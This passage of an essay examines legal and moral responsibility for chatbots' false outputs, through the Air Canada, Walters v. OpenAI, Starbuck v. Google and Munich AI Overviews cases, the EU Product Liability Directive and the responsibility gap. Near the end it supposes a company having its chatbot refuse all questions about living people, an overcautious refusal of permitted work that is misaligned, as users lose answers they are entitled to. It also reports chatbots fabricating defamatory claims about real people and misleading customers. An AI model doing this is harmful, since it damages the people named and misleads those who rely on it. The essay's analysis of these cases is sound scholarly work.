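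This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline defended itself badly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms that it never produced. But the result seems right, and it doesn't depend on whether chatbots can assert things. The airline wrote the policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it. One of its employees had admitted in an email that the answer contained "misleading words". The customer had no reason to suspect that an airline was wrong about its own fares.

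If the airline's chatbot had given advice about blood-pressure tablets, the airline would have had no special knowledge of the subject, and a customer would have had less reason to rely on the advice. Reasoning based on the company's knowledge and the customer's reliance therefore applies better to a pharmacy chain's bot than to a general chatbot.

### The developer and the person it is wrong about

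When a chatbot makes false claims about a person, the victim may never have used it. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and its output falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters faced an accusation of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes at length from the May 2025 order that dismissed the case. (This Goldman is a law professor, not the epistemologist.)

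The Georgia court rejected the claim on several grounds, the first being that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction and had seen repeated warnings about it. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also displayed warnings that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. The ABA Journal reports that the false claims came only after further questions, and that Riehl established within about an hour and a half that they were untrue. He never published them.

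The court also found no negligence. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability (liability without fault), under which nobody could operate a large language model, however carefully they tried to reduce its errors. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonably careful company would have done differently. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the leading company in an industry more or less sets the standard for reasonable care, so it will usually meet that standard easily.

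Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, which makes his case a poor guide to other cases. The Minnesota company Wolf River Electric, by contrast, claims that customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's Attorney General had sued it. The company is seeking more than $100 million from Google, and in January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to a state court, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

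A second American decision went the other way, though only at an early stage. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist Robert Starbuck lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products between August and October 2025, including false claims that he had a criminal record and that women had accused him of sexual assault. Google doesn't contend that they are true. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit. It did not decide whether Google is liable, because at that stage a judge must accept the plaintiff's allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win.

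Some of those allegations rest on outputs from the same systems that Starbuck accuses of making things up. According to his complaint, Google's AI "admitted" that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google objected that he can't accuse the system of fabrication and then rely on its outputs as evidence. The judge thought it at least possible that these outputs were accurate. That possibility is enough to let a lawsuit proceed, but the outputs are very weak evidence, since a chatbot's description of its own design needn't have any causal connection to that design.

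Starbuck's better argument is that Google knew the claims about him were false. American law requires a public figure to prove that the defendant either knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Because Google is a company, Starbuck must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. This is hard to prove for a chatbot's sentence, because nobody at the company thought about the sentence before it appeared. But Starbuck says he complained publicly in 2023 and that Google's legal department received two letters before any of the 22 outputs. If those letters identified the false claims and the people responsible did nothing, they could no longer claim that the outputs were unforeseeable.

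### What disclaimers can do

Google argued that its warnings should defeat Starbuck's claim, as OpenAI's warnings had helped defeat Walters's claim. The Delaware judge left the question open, because the court had no evidence of which users had seen which warnings.

A Munich court was less receptive in LG München I (2026), a case about Google's AI Overviews. The overviews had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. Google argued that it merely displays other people's information in response to searches, and that the statements weren't its own. German law normally makes a search engine liable only once someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. The court nonetheless held Google responsible for the overviews and ordered it not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

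Vetrugno (2026) remarks in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that the theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary. According to The Decoder, the court reasoned that the overviews made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, so the owners of those pages weren't responsible for them, and that the publishers would have had no effective remedy if Google wasn't responsible either. The court also rejected the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the sources. It reasoned that an overview makes sense on its own, as a newspaper's teaser does, and that the feature would lose much of its point if everyone considered it unreliable. Google has stressed that the ruling isn't final.

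The Georgia and Munich decisions conflict less than they seem to. Walters wanted a finding of fault and damages, and the only known reader of the output about him was Riehl, a journalist who had strong reasons to doubt it and soon disproved it. The publishers wanted an order to stop, which doesn't require fault in German law, and an ordinary searcher knows much less than Riehl did.

Disclaimers can shift some responsibility to the user, but only as far as the user can act on them. Riehl could tell from a warning such as "I can't open this link" what was wrong with that answer. A general notice under every answer doesn't identify what is wrong with any one of them, and it does little to protect the person the answer is about, who never agreed to it and is harmed if readers ignore it.

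### Physical harm and the new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer has to pay even if it wasn't careless. The claimant still has to show a defect, damage and a link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume the defect or the link if the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability, and according to the directive's preamble, a warning doesn't by itself make a defective product safe.

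This would help the woman if the two tablets injured her, but it wouldn't have helped Moffatt or Walters, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to a reputation. Even her claim might fail, because the preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that had recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the physical newspaper.

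A company could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is like the horseradish column. The woman could reply that the software produces the answer, so a tendency to give dangerous answers is a defect in the software itself. Her argument seems better, because companies sell chatbots only for their output, but no court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

### The responsibility gap

Behind these cases is a more general worry, which Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. Applied to chatbots, it runs roughly as follows:

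1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she could foresee it and had some control over it.
2. The people who build and run a learning system control it, but they can't foresee its particular outputs.
3. The people who rely on an output have no control over how the system produces it.
4. The system itself can't be responsible.
5. So when a misleading output causes harm, there may be nobody who is responsible for it.

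The best-known example of a responsibility gap is Robert Sparrow's from 2007, in which an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander, and senseless to blame the weapon. Sparrow and Flenady add that little would change if the machine only listed targets and soldiers routinely attacked them. In both cases people act on a machine's output without being able to vouch for it, so Sparrow and Flenady think a responsibility gap is also a testimony gap.

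The second premise is true of single outputs, but a developer can foresee error rates. If a million people a day ask about medicines and one answer in a thousand is dangerous, the company can predict about a thousand dangerous answers a day. It also decides whether to release the system, which questions it may answer, and how it is tested. Similarly, a firework manufacturer can't tell which rocket will misfire, but it is still held responsible for how many do.

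So someone is often to blame, though for an earlier decision rather than for the output. But sometimes the developer tested well, the deployer restricted the system sensibly, the user checked what she could, and a wrong answer still got through. Nobody is to blame in those cases, and it isn't obvious that anyone should be. When a patient has an allergic reaction that no doctor could have predicted, we call it bad luck. The lack of anyone to blame is more troubling when a company could have measured its error rates and chose not to, because its ignorance then looks like an excuse it arranged for itself, one that Clifford's shipowner could also have given.

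### Naming someone, paying anyway, or sharing the blame

One remedy is to require a named person to vouch for a system's outputs. Sparrow and Flenady think a community can reasonably accept this person's word if she is suitably qualified and placed, and usually has some way of telling whether the machine is working. The community can withdraw its acceptance later, much as judges revise earlier decisions.

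Whether it is fair to blame a pharmacist for an AI's wrong answer that she approved depends on what she vouches for. If she has to approve two hundred drafts an hour, she has 18 seconds for each. If her employer makes her answer for every one, she is there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, and experiments on automation bias suggest that many people who supervise AI are in one. It would be fairer to have her vouch for the result of a test she supervised, such as that at most 1% of the AI's answers to a stated class of questions were wrong. She could have checked that result, so she deserves blame if it is false, but not if a patient happens to get one of the wrong answers.

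Strict liability avoids the problem by not blaming anyone. The company pays because it profits from the system and can spread the cost. The Georgia court feared that this would make language models impossible to operate, but that depends on how often answers cause injury and how much compensation is owed. If one answer in ten million led to an injury worth €50,000, compensation would cost half a cent per answer. The fear is more reasonable for defamation, since a single false sentence can lead to a claim like Wolf River's, and a company might respond by having its chatbot refuse all questions about living people. Compensating the woman also wouldn't settle epistemic blame, that is, whether she had been foolish to believe the answer or the company had been reckless to offer it.

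The last proposal is to share responsibility among everyone involved. The danger is that each party points to the others, as Air Canada pointed to its chatbot and Google to its users. The proposal works better if each party is held responsible for what it could have done. The airline could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own policy, and Hancock could have looked up his references. A developer can measure error rates and act on complaints, which no user can do. The user can read the leaflet and mention that she has only one kidney.

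On this approach, the developer deserves most of the blame for the injury of a patient with kidney failure if its own tests showed that 30% of answers were wrong for such patients and it released the system for them without a warning. The patient bears some of the blame if she also ignored an explicit instruction to ask a pharmacist first. If the tests were good, the warnings were specific, and she did everything a layperson could, nobody deserves blame. It would then be wrong to look for a culprit just so that she gets paid, since strict liability can compensate her without anyone being at fault.
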